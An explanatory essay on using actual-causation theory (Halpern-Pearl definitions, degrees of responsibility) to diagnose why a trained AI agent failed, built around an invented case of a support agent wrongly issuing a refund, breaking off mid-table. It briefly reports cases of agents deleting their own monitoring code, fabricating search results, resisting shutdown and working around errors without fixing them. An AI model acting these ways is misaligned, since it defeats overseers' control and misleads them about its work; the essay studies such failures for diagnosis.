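# Settling rival causal explanations for a single failure of a trained agent

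## What it means to explain one failed episode

A trained agent is a computer system that acts in some environment by a rule it has learned rather than one a programmer wrote. Examples include robots, game-playing programs and language models that answer customers' mail. When such an agent fails, several explanations usually fit: it misread something, pursued the wrong goal, held a false belief, had unclear instructions or broken tools, or was unlucky. Deciding between them takes experiments on the agent and some theory of causation, which philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have supplied.

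An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. The choice is often random, so the same input can lead to different actions. An observation is whatever reaches the agent, such as a camera image, a message or the output of a program. It rarely shows the full state of the environment, which *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) splits into a part that the agent observes and a latent part that it does not. An episode is one run from start to outcome, and its written record is called a trajectory or, for a language model, a transcript. The policy comes from training. In reinforcement learning, as *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) describes it, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the best policy is the one that collects the most total reward.

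A transcript shows what the agent observed and did, but not why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that deletes the code monitoring its own actions. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but if it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter. The deletion looks the same in both cases. Words like "meant" and "believed" need some care with software. The post uses "motivation" to mean only a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations, which is enough for a diagnosis.

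### A wrongly issued refund

The following case is an invention, for illustration only. A shop uses a language model as its support agent. A customer asks for a refund on an item that the shop never got back, and the agent issues it. The customer's message contained a false instruction, a made-up rule that such refunds are automatic. The order record was stale and listed the item as returned. The agent also skipped a check with the warehouse that would have stopped the refund. Write F=1 for the wrong refund, M=1 for the false instruction, R=1 for the stale record and K=0 for the skipped check. Suppose the agent works like this:

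F = (M or R) and not K

Here "not K" means the check did not take place. Without the check, either piece of bad information is enough for a refund. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a similar recurring failure in real agents, which accept a user's loose description of a device when a diagnostic tool is available to check it.

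The four variables and the equation make up a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine the values of some from the values of others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern stresses that the equality sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous (here M, R and K), and those that the equations determine are endogenous (here F).

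The model is causal because of how it treats interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone pressed it) and determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas at 3, the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and solve again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of the one it sets. In the refund case, setting K to 1 changes F to 0, but setting M to 0 leaves F at 1 because the stale record is still there.

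The equation is a claim about the agent and may be wrong. Halpern defines cause only relative to a model, and he denies that there is always one right model. He counts this as an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents the world. The choice of variables matters as much as the equations, because nobody could name the skipped check as a cause in a model without K.

### This run, or runs like it

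"Why did the agent issue this refund?" calls for different evidence than "Why do agents like this one issue wrong refunds?" Courts have long treated these two kinds of question separately. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show general causation (that Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (that it caused theirs). The court found the general claim unproven for doses up to 40 mg and open to consideration at 80 mg. In the two test cases, it held that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation.

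Philosophers call these type and token causation. Dawid and Musio point out that the token question is odd because every event in it is known. The patient took the drug and developed diabetes, and the only uncertainty is whether the drug caused the diabetes. An investigator reading a transcript is in the same position, because the false instruction and the refund are both in the text and the uncertainty is whether one caused the other.

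The two questions can have different answers. Across thousands of conversations, false instructions would raise the number of wrong refunds, because most order records are correct and the message then determines the outcome. In this run, deleting only the instruction would have changed nothing. Formal definitions of actual cause are meant to settle whether the instruction still counts as a cause in such a case. *Type and Token Causality*, a short online essay, gives an example from robotics in which every obstacle in a room can affect whether an agent succeeds in pushing a block, but only the nearby ones do on a given occasion. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) argues that attribution should use the individual's causal diagram, because a population's diagram is the sum of the diagrams for its individuals.

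Error rates alone cannot explain a single failure, and Schulte and Poupart show why for learning agents. They distinguish a what-if question ("What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?") from a hindsight question, which adds the known result ("I failed to score"). Any explanation of a failed episode answers a hindsight question. An agent that learns from its own experience can answer the what-if question from ordinary conditional probabilities. It cannot answer the hindsight question that way, because the failure is evidence about conditions that were hidden at the time, and using that evidence requires a causal model.

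### Causes in the episode and causes in training

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour, which is the event that sets it off, from its structuring causes, which are why such an event has that effect. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. For a trained agent, the triggering causes occur in the episode, while much of the structuring happens in training.

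In a variant of the refund case, the order record correctly reads "return requested", but the agent takes this to mean "returned" and issues a refund. One engineer concludes that the agent misread the record. Another concludes that training rewarded haste. Both can be right, because a reward for speed may have produced a policy that skims, and skimming may have caused the misreading. The first explanation predicts that a clearer label would have prevented the refund, which is consistent with the second's prediction that an agent trained without the speed bonus would have read the label properly.

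*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts a similar case, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after testers had planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The fabrication looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Adversarial training had taught it to ignore such text. A complete explanation has to include both the model's mistake in the episode and the habit it had learned in training.

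Researchers mostly test causes in the prompt, because editing a prompt is easier than retraining a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a full investigation by prompt edits at one or two dollars. They also say that their explanations cover neither the model's internal computation nor the training data behind the behaviour.

### When two explanations are rivals

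Two explanations are rivals only if they predict different results under some change to the message, the record, the tools, the instructions or the training. Otherwise, no experiment can decide between them. "It misread the record" and "training rewarded haste" are not rivals as they stand, but they become rivals if someone adds that any agent, however trained, would have misread the record.

The definition relies on predictions because nothing firmer is available. *Model Incrimination*, a study of why models take worrying actions, states that there is no ground truth about a model's reasons and relies on independent experiments that converge. Karvonen and colleagues likewise judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model does when the input changes. In one of their cases, while explaining a script, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were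 named "max" and "min". Renaming the parameters should remove the error if the names misled the model, but not if it couldn't do the calculation. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with "a" and "b".

For the refund, four different accounts of the agent all fit the transcript. Each gives F=1 when M=1, R=1 and K=0.

| Account of the agent | Delete the false instruction | Correct the record | Do both | Force the check |
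|---|---|---|---|---|
| It heeds only the message: F = M and not K | no refund | refund | no refund | no refund |
| It heeds only the record: F = R and not K | refund | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| It needs both: F = (M and R) and not K | no refund | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| Either is enough: F = (M or R) and not K | refund | refund | no refund | no refund |

The first two interventions together separate all four accounts, but the last two don't help to tell any of them apart. An engineer who forces the check and sees the refund disappear can't conclude that the message was to blame, because the refund would have disappeared under any of the four accounts.

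Philosophers of science often use a looser idea of competition. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that hypotheses compete whenever accepting one lowers the probability of the other in light of the evidence, even if both could be true. An asteroid impact and massive volcanism are competitors of this kind over the death of the dinosaurs. For two hypotheses H and H′ that are independent beforehand, their condition for competing over evidence E comes to this:

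Pr(E | both) × Pr(E | neither) < Pr(E | H only) × Pr(E | H′ only)

With the check skipped, the refund case gives 1 × 0 < 1 × 1, so "the message contained a false instruction" and "the record was stale" compete, even though both are true. Once an investigator knows about the stale record, the refund is no longer evidence of a false instruction. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, raises the related puzzle that a hypothesis with one cause can apparently compete with a hypothesis that joins several causes, although the second seems to entail the first.

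The table avoids this by including "only" in the equations. Schupbach and Glass object to replacing the hypotheses that scientists hold with tidier, mutually exclusive ones, which they argue ignores the competition actually going on. Their objection seems right about the extinction of the dinosaurs, since nobody can rerun the Cretaceous without the asteroid. But an investigator can often rerun an agent without the message, and then mutually exclusive hypotheses are useful because they make clear which experiment would decide between them.

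Sometimes the experiment shows that several causes contributed. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email. According to a file the model could read, the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% only when they also removed several other considerations, such as legal risk. Ethical concern was the largest single driver, but explaining the disclosure by ethics did not rule out explaining it by legal risk too.

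### The usual rivals

Six explanations come up again and again when an agent fails. Each makes a prediction of its own.

- Misperception: the right information reached the agent, which took it in wrongly. Presenting the same fact more legibly should remove the failure.
- Wrong goal: the agent had the facts and worked towards something its operators did not want, such as closing tickets fast. Better facts should change little, and the failure should become more common the better it serves that goal.
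- False belief: the agent read its observations correctly but they left it with something untrue, as a stale record does. Supplying the truth should remove the failure, with goal and instructions unchanged.
- Unclear instructions: the request allowed a reading that nobody intended. Rewording it should remove the failure, with the facts unchanged.
- Faulty environment: a tool or simulator broke. After a repair, the same actions should succeed.
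- Chance: the policy or the environment took an unlikely turn. With nothing changed, most repeat runs should succeed.

Existing taxonomies make similar distinctions, usually by reading runs rather than intervening in them. *AgentRx* (2026) gives its judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions that separates an agent whose reasoning contradicts a tool's output from one that misunderstood what the user wanted. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), reviewers separated misread objects from wrongly applied rules, and did not count a run as a model error when its main cause was a backend or simulator fault. In practice, one failure can easily fit several categories. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a web page loads slowly behind a pop-up banner, and the agent acts as if it had reached one person's profile while the screen still shows another's. The study classifies this as an environment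 disturbance, but it is also a false belief and arguably a misperception.

When two of the six explanations do make different predictions, a small edit can be enough to decide between them. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, and the resistance vanished once the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority. This result is expected if the instructions were unclear, but not if the model had a drive for self-preservation. Such a test can also support an explanation based on motive. In a case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a code library full of old type errors that blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it worked around the errors instead of fixing them. If it was avoiding effort, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer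 errors, and it did. If it mistakenly thought that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

Chance is hard to treat as a rival explanation because it is compatible with the others on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely it is to explode. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, but turning the dial was still a cause. The philosopher David Lewis accordingly counted one event as depending on a second if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Suppose a false instruction raises the chance of a wrong refund from one in a hundred to one in three, and the agent issues a wrong refund. The shop was unlucky,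 and the instruction was also a cause. "Bad luck" rivals "the false instruction" only if it means that the wrong refund would have been about as likely without the instruction.

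## When one event is the actual cause of another

Courts usually decide whether an act caused an injury by the but-for test, which asks whether the injury would have occurred without the act. Halpern traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748. In the refund case, only the skipped warehouse check passes the test, since the false instruction and the stale record were each enough to produce the refund without the other. The test seems incomplete as a definition of cause, because it excludes both pieces of bad information even though there would have been no refund with an honest message and a correct record.

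Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, make the same point with an election. Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. Mr. B would still have won if any one vote had changed, so no single vote is a but-for cause of his victory. Had the result been 6–5, each of the six winning votes would have been a but-for cause. The 11–0 vote is a case of overdetermination, in which the events that occurred were more than enough to produce the outcome. In the simplest kind, either of two events would have been enough on its own, as when lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match.

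In the other standard counterexample, two children with perfect aim, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. This is preemption, in which one event produces the outcome and cuts off another that would otherwise have produced it. A definition can deal with the election by counting every winning vote as a cause, but it must also distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

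Most modern definitions keep the but-for test but change the circumstances in which they apply it. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) puts it, one event causes another if it passes the but-for test once we take some suitable condition as given. Researchers mostly disagree about which conditions are suitable.

### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes their account as still the most influential, though the field has not agreed on a definition and some authors now argue for having several.

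Some notation is needed to state it. X = x is the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together, and φ is the outcome. S is the causal model along with the actual values of its exogenous variables. "S ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in S, and "[X ← x′] φ" means that φ holds after an intervention sets X to x′. The 2005 definition has three conditions:

- AC1: S ⊨ (X = x) and φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
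- AC2: The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that
  - (a) S ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ. With W set to w, changing X removes the outcome.
  - (b) S ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z\* stands for their actual values. With X left as it was, the outcome stays, even if we make only some of the changes to W and return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
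- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant details out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that other things may be changed first. If five of the other voters in the election had chosen Mr. G, Mr. B would have won 6–5 and any one of his remaining votes would have decided the result, so each of the eleven votes is a cause. (Degrees of responsibility are based on how many votes must change first.) On its own, AC2(a) counts too many events as causes. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy, so Billy's throw would be a cause too.

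AC2(b) rules Billy out, but only in a model that represents whose rock hit the bottle. If the only equation is "the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws", the two throws play identical roles and no definition could separate them. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit. With ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, and BS for the bottle shattering, the equations are:

SH = ST

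BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

In the actual case, ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws even if we return BH to its actual value of 0. It doesn't shatter, because neither rock hits it, and Halpern finds that no other choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. To test Suzy's throw, we suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if she throws, and returning other variables to their actual values makes no difference, so her throw is a cause.

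The words "only some of the changes" in AC2(b) are the 2005 correction, which handles an example by Hopkins and Pearl. In the example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot and C does. The 2001 definition counted A's loading the gun as a cause of death, because it allowed us to suppose that B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner die when we change only what C did. In that case nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's act is not a cause.

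### What changed in 2015

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from how people would defend the verdict on Suzy. They would point out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not, which is a fact about the actual situation. He therefore stops allowing imagined changes to the other variables. An investigator may only freeze them at the values they really had. AC1 and AC3 stay the same, and AC2 becomes:

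- AC2 (2015): There is a set W of variables, with actual values w\*, and a value x′ such that S ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] not φ.

AC2(b) is no longer necessary. If X and W all have their actual values, the outcome is the actual outcome, so AC2(b) holds automatically.

Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we freeze BH at 0 (Billy's rock doesn't hit) and remove her throw, the bottle survives even though Billy still throws. No similar freeze shows that Billy's throw is a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws.

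The 2015 definition is stricter than the earlier two. A but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and anything that is even part of a cause under the 2015 version was a cause under the earlier ones, but the reverse does not hold. In one of Halpern's examples, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Adding a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, makes B's two supporters causes of A's victory under the older definitions but not under the 2015 one. They count as causes under the older definitions because, if eight of A's voters had moved to the third candidate, A would lead by only 9 votes to 8, and one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by moving too.

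The stricter rule has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. In the forest fire where lightning and a match are each enough, freezing one while removing the other leaves the fire burning, so neither alone is a cause under this rule. Together they are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". Likewise, any six votes in the 11–0 election are jointly a cause. Halpern considers this arguably an advantage, because the 2015 definition makes lightning and match separate causes if the fire needs both and a joint cause if either is enough. The 2005 definition gives the same verdict in both cases.

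### Two models of the refund

Halpern allows only endogenous variables to be causes, so M, R and K now each have an equation that copies their value from the background. As before, the message contained a false instruction (M=1), the record was stale (R=1) and the agent skipped the check (K=0).

Model A is the original equation, in which the agent weighs both sources and either is enough:

F = (M or R) and not K

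Under the 2005 definition, the false instruction (M=1) is a cause. If we put R in the group W and set it to 0, the refund depends on M, and with M at 1 it goes ahead whether or not we return R to its actual value. The stale record (R=1) is a cause by the same argument with the roles reversed. Under the 2015 definition, we may only freeze R at its actual value of 1, which keeps the refund in place when M changes. Neither M=1 nor R=1 is therefore a cause alone, but they are a cause jointly because changing both stops the refund.

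In model B, the agent acts on the message first and turns to the record only if the message gives it no reason to refund. Two more variables represent this. A_M is 1 if the agent acts on the message, and A_R is 1 if it acts on the record:

A_M = M

A_R = R and not A_M

F = (A_M or A_R) and not K

In this episode, A_M is 1 and A_R is 0. The equations have the same form as those for the two rocks, with the message in Suzy's place and the record in Billy's. If we freeze A_R at 0 and delete the false instruction, there is no refund, so M=1 is a cause. Correcting the record changes nothing, whatever we freeze, because the agent was never going to use it. R=1 is not a cause or part of one. The 2005 definition gives the same answers here.

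| Event | But-for test, A and B | Model A, 2005 | Model A, 2015 | Model B, 2005 and 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instruction (M=1) | fails | cause | cause only jointly with R=1 | cause |
| Stale record (R=1) | fails | cause | cause only jointly with M=1 | not a cause |
| Skipped check (K=0) | passes | cause | cause | cause |

F has the same value in models A and B for each of the eight combinations of M, R and K, so the agent issues a refund in the same circumstances under both. Editing the message, the record or the check therefore cannot show which model is right, and the evidence has to come from inside the network.

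Removing an actual cause does not always prevent the failure. In Model B, the false instruction caused the refund, but without it the agent would have used the stale record and issued the same refund. An engineer who wants to prevent another such refund should look at the skipped check, which is the only but-for cause of the three.

### The choice of variables

Models A and B differ only in two intermediate variables, which determine whether the record was a cause. Halpern shows how much adding variables can change the causes in the forest-fire example, and the same method works in model A. We can add three variables that represent a refund on the message alone, on the record alone, or on both. In the actual episode, only "both" is 1. If we hold the other two at 0 and delete the false instruction, "both" becomes 0, "record alone" stays at 0, and there is no refund. M=1 is now a cause by itself,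 and by symmetry so is R=1. If we add only the variable for "record alone", the false instruction is a cause and the stale record is not part of any cause, as in model B.

Halpern calls this a feature. Including variables for the mechanism suggests that we care about the mechanism, and if we include a variable for only one route, we have asked only about that route. This reply is reasonable when the model just frames a question, but it is less satisfactory for a trained agent, because A_M and A_R look like a description of how the agent works. Someone could include them only because the message interested them more than the record, and then report as a discovery that the record played no part. The conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the agent has two separate routes to a refund and uses one only when the other is inactive.

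Another of his examples is harder to defend. A railway engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable represents which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If two variables, "went left" and "went right", represent the same railway, the flip is a cause, because when "went left" is held at 0 and the switch is not flipped, the train is on neither track and never arrives.

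Some critics think structural equations are the wrong tool. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) argues that their static view of the world is poorly suited to stories that unfold over time. Its own definition treats an event as relevant only if it happened, or became impossible, before the effect first arose. Halpern answers that each variable can be given a time index, and that doing so changes nothing essential in the rock-throwing case. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) builds time into the framework itself, so that an intervention specifies when it happens as well as what it changes. In the paper's example, a medicine works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days, so knowing that the patient took it twice does not settle whether it will work. The paper's models also permit feedback loops,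 which the standard definitions exclude. Both features suit agents, because an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, and a correction to the order record helps only if it arrives before the agent reads it.

### The choice of alternative value

To test whether an event was a cause, we have to replace it with an alternative. AC2 requires only that some value x′ removes the outcome, so *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) interprets it as a contrastive condition, in which an event is a cause relative to a particular alternative. When a variable can only be 0 or 1, there is only one alternative, so this dependence is easy to miss.

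Adding a third possible value for the customer's message can change which events count as causes. M=0 still means that the message mentions no refund rule and M=1 that it contains the false one, while M=2 means that it quotes the shop's real rule, which allows no refund until the warehouse has the item. If an agent reminded of the real rule refuses the refund whatever the order record contains, and model A is otherwise correct, then changing M from 1 to 2 stops the refund, so the false instruction is a but-for cause. Under the 2015 definition, the pair "M=1 and R=1" is then no longer a minimal cause, because M=1 is a cause by itself, and R=1 is no longer even part of a cause. The message and the record in the episode are the same as before, and we have only considered another message the customer might have sent.

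The older definitions have this problem in a different place, since they also permit changes to the other variables. In Halpern's pollution case, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms were enough to kill them, A is a cause under every version of the definition. Under the older definitions, B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79. Under the 2015 definition, B is not a cause in either case. Halpern is unsure that this is right, because B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, and he suggests handling the matter with degrees of responsibility and blame.

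"The false instruction caused the refund" is therefore an incomplete claim without a stated alternative to that instruction. It could mean that the agent would have refused the refund if the message had contained no rule, or if it had contained the right rule. These are different claims and need separate tests.

### Normality

Halpern handles the train example by excluding imagined situations that are too abnormal, an idea he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). He calls the frozen variables and the alternative value a "witness" to the cause. Here the witness is a world in which the switch points left but the train doesn't go left. In the basic version of the idea, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. "Normal" can mean what is statistically usual or what moral, legal or other norms prescribe.

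The idea came from cases like this one. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man drinks it and survives. Under all three definitions, the antidote caused his survival, because he dies if we keep the poison in place and remove the antidote. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote, so a world with poison and no antidote contradicts the story, and an appeal to normality can exclude it.

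But Suzy's case has the same structure. The witness for her throw is a world in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock misses although he has perfect aim. If that world is abnormal, as it seems to be, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. This is Rosenberg and Glymour's main complaint in their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. Halpern writes in the book that the world "does not seem so abnormal", but they think this assumes what he needs to show. They count at least four versions of the normality condition, several of which he introduced to repair the one before, and find that none of them handles the rock-throwing case, which the plain 2015 definition gets right. In the last version, Halpern prefers the witness that requires the fewest interventions. Holding a variable at its actual value counts as an intervention, so a witness ranks lower the more variables it holds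 this way.

Their objection also applies to model B. The witness for the false instruction is a world in which the message is harmless, the record shows the item as returned, and the agent still doesn't act on the record. Under the model's equations, this would never happen. Anyone who excludes the train's witness as abnormal needs a reason to admit this one. It is safest to report both that the agent acted on the message and that it would have issued the refund anyway.

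It is hard to give up normality altogether, however, because a purely counterfactual test counts too many omissions as causes. Philosophers illustrate this with a bed of flowers that wither because nobody waters them. The flowers would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so the test counts her failure to do so as a cause. The skipped warehouse check is also an omission, and so is every shop employee's failure to walk over and look at the shelf. The check differs because it was part of the agent's job. A shop can write down what it expects its agent to do, so the relevant norms may be less vague here than in ordinary life.

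### Rival definitions and unwelcome verdicts

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) objects to how researchers have debated actual causation, revising a definition each time they find an example where it gives a strange answer. He doubts that this can ever settle the matter, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He defines six kinds of sufficiency and two kinds of necessity, which combine into twelve definitions of cause.

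One of the twelve is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, which helps explain that definition's odd result for model A. It uses a weak kind of sufficiency, in which a set of conditions is sufficient if the outcome follows when everything else runs as it actually did. By that standard, skipping the check was sufficient for a refund because the record was in fact stale, so the false instruction was not necessary. A stronger kind of sufficiency requires the outcome to follow whatever values the other variables take. Skipping the check is then not sufficient, since the record might have been correct, but skipping the check combined with the false instruction is. The false instruction is a necessary element of that set, and the stale record is a necessary element of another, so each is a cause. The disagreement over model A is therefore about what "sufficient" means, and no experiment on the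 agent would resolve it.

Beckers recommends defining actual causation in terms of sufficiency along a particular causal route. He reports that this definition does better than the Halpern-Pearl definitions on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, judged almost entirely by their intuitions, and that it is more consistent across six other cases that closely resemble one another. Because he explains why examples can't produce a consensus, he claims only that his definition does better than the alternatives.

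Rosenberg and Glymour raise a different case. A gang leader shoots a man, and his henchman, who always does as the leader does, shoots at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the man. Under the 2015 definition, the leader's shot is a cause of the death, but the henchman's is neither a cause nor part of one. They call this morally intolerable. The problem remains even if the henchman obeys only some of the time. Halpern handles chance by treating a random process as a set of deterministic cases, each with a probability, and adding up the probabilities of the cases in which the event is a cause. The henchman's action is a cause in none of them, so the probability that it was a cause is zero, however unreliable he is.

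They accept the same verdict when the parts are mechanical. If a stuck component forces a second one to give the wrong signal, and either signal alone would produce the fault, the repair is to replace the stuck component. The refund case would be similar if the customer's message had also caused the record to change to "returned", perhaps because a tool copies customers' statements into the order file. Only the message would then be a cause. That verdict helps an engineer find where the trouble began, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the tool's maker had done anything wrong.

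Halpern himself does not accept every result of the plain 2015 definition. In one example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first disagrees with all four others, the first voter's choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go, the other three vote to stay, and they go. If the second person had voted to stay, they would still have gone, because the first would have disagreed with all the others. Only the first vote is a cause under the 2015 definition, but Halpern's intuition is that both are. He gets that answer by adding variables for which part of the rule applied. *Dynamic Causality* (2023) argues that the 2015 definition also gives wrong answers on some other simple models. It offers a replacement that gives the same causes on the widely discussed examples and takes less computation.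 Halpern writes that he knows of no way to prove a definition right and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

### Finding actual causes automatically

Applying any of these definitions by hand is practical for three or four variables. The 2015 definition requires a search over sets of variables to freeze, and twenty other variables give more than a million sets. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under this definition is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The 2005 definition is even harder to apply, which Halpern considers an advantage of his 2015 revision.

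Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, found that earlier programs for exact answers handled only variables with two values and needed to know every equation, which nobody does for a large neural network. Their own method needs a list of variables and possible values, a procedure that checks whether a given intervention removes the outcome, and a score for how close the intervention came to removing it. The procedure can be a simulator or a controllable physical system, so in principle it could be the agent itself, run again with the change. At each stage, the search keeps and extends the most promising interventions and discards any that contain a smaller cause it has already found. When the system behaves randomly, another of their algorithms spends more of its repeated runs on the interventions whose effect is still uncertain.

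The method recovered an approximation of the full set of causes on a test system of varying size, and on versions of it with more values and with random behaviour. Users can choose between speed and completeness. The method's weak point is the score, which somebody has to design for each problem. For the refund, a programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as nearly refusing it.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) returns to the robot that pushes a block in a room full of obstacles. By the usual definitions, every obstacle's position is a cause of a successful push, even when the obstacle is far away, because it could have been right in front of the block.

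Their remedy is to divide all possible states into regions according to what the outcome depends on. Most states fall in a region where only the robot's position matters, and moving an obstacle within that region makes no difference. In a small region where an obstacle is close to the block's path, the positions of both the robot and the obstacle matter. An object is a cause only if the actual state lies in a region where the outcome depends on that object. This serves some of the purpose of normality without requiring anyone to rank situations by how normal they are. The division into regions can be learned from recorded data. One neural network selects which objects to consider in a given state, a second predicts the outcome from those alone, and training rewards accurate predictions from few objects.

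They tested the method in a two-dimensional pushing task and in a small version of the video game Breakout. It misidentified causes 13% of the time in the pushing task and 3.6% in Breakout, compared with 22% and 10% for the best of three existing methods. The right answers came from the simulators, which record when objects interact, so the test measures how well the method detects that one thing affected another by contact. The test doesn't include cases like Suzy and Billy. The method also explains why the block or the ball moved as it did, not why the agent chose its action, which is usually the question when an agent has failed.

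For language-model agents, researchers have mostly used simpler methods. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model, intervenes on one step and reruns the rest. A wrongly issued refund is among the failures this method is meant to explain. *CausalFlow* (2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration. Its program prompts a language model for several small corrections to a step, tries each one and reruns everything that follows. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success.

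That procedure freezes nothing, so it is the but-for test again and can miss the same actual causes. If a correction only stops the agent from trusting the message, the stale record still produces the refund, and the step where the agent trusted the message scores 0. The step also scores 0 in model B, where the false instruction was an actual cause. The score also depends on which corrections the language model proposes. If one of them has the agent doubt the message and call the warehouse, the refund no longer happens and the same step scores 1.

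## Degrees of responsibility and blame

Every definition of actual cause gives a yes-or-no answer, but an investigator often wants to know how much an event mattered. In model A, either piece of bad information is enough for a refund, and the false instruction, the stale record and the skipped check are all causes under the 2005 definition. Yet carrying out the check would have stopped the refund, while removing the instruction alone would not have. Chockler and Halpern measure this difference with a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. They calculate a separate number, the degree of blame, from what the actor knew beforehand.

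### Counting the changes

An event that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. If it did cause the outcome, its degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. After a 6–5 vote, each winning vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before any single vote matters, so each winning vote has a degree of 1/6. After 1001–0, it would be 1/501.

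The two models of the refund give these scores:

| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False instruction (M=1) | 1/2 | 1 |
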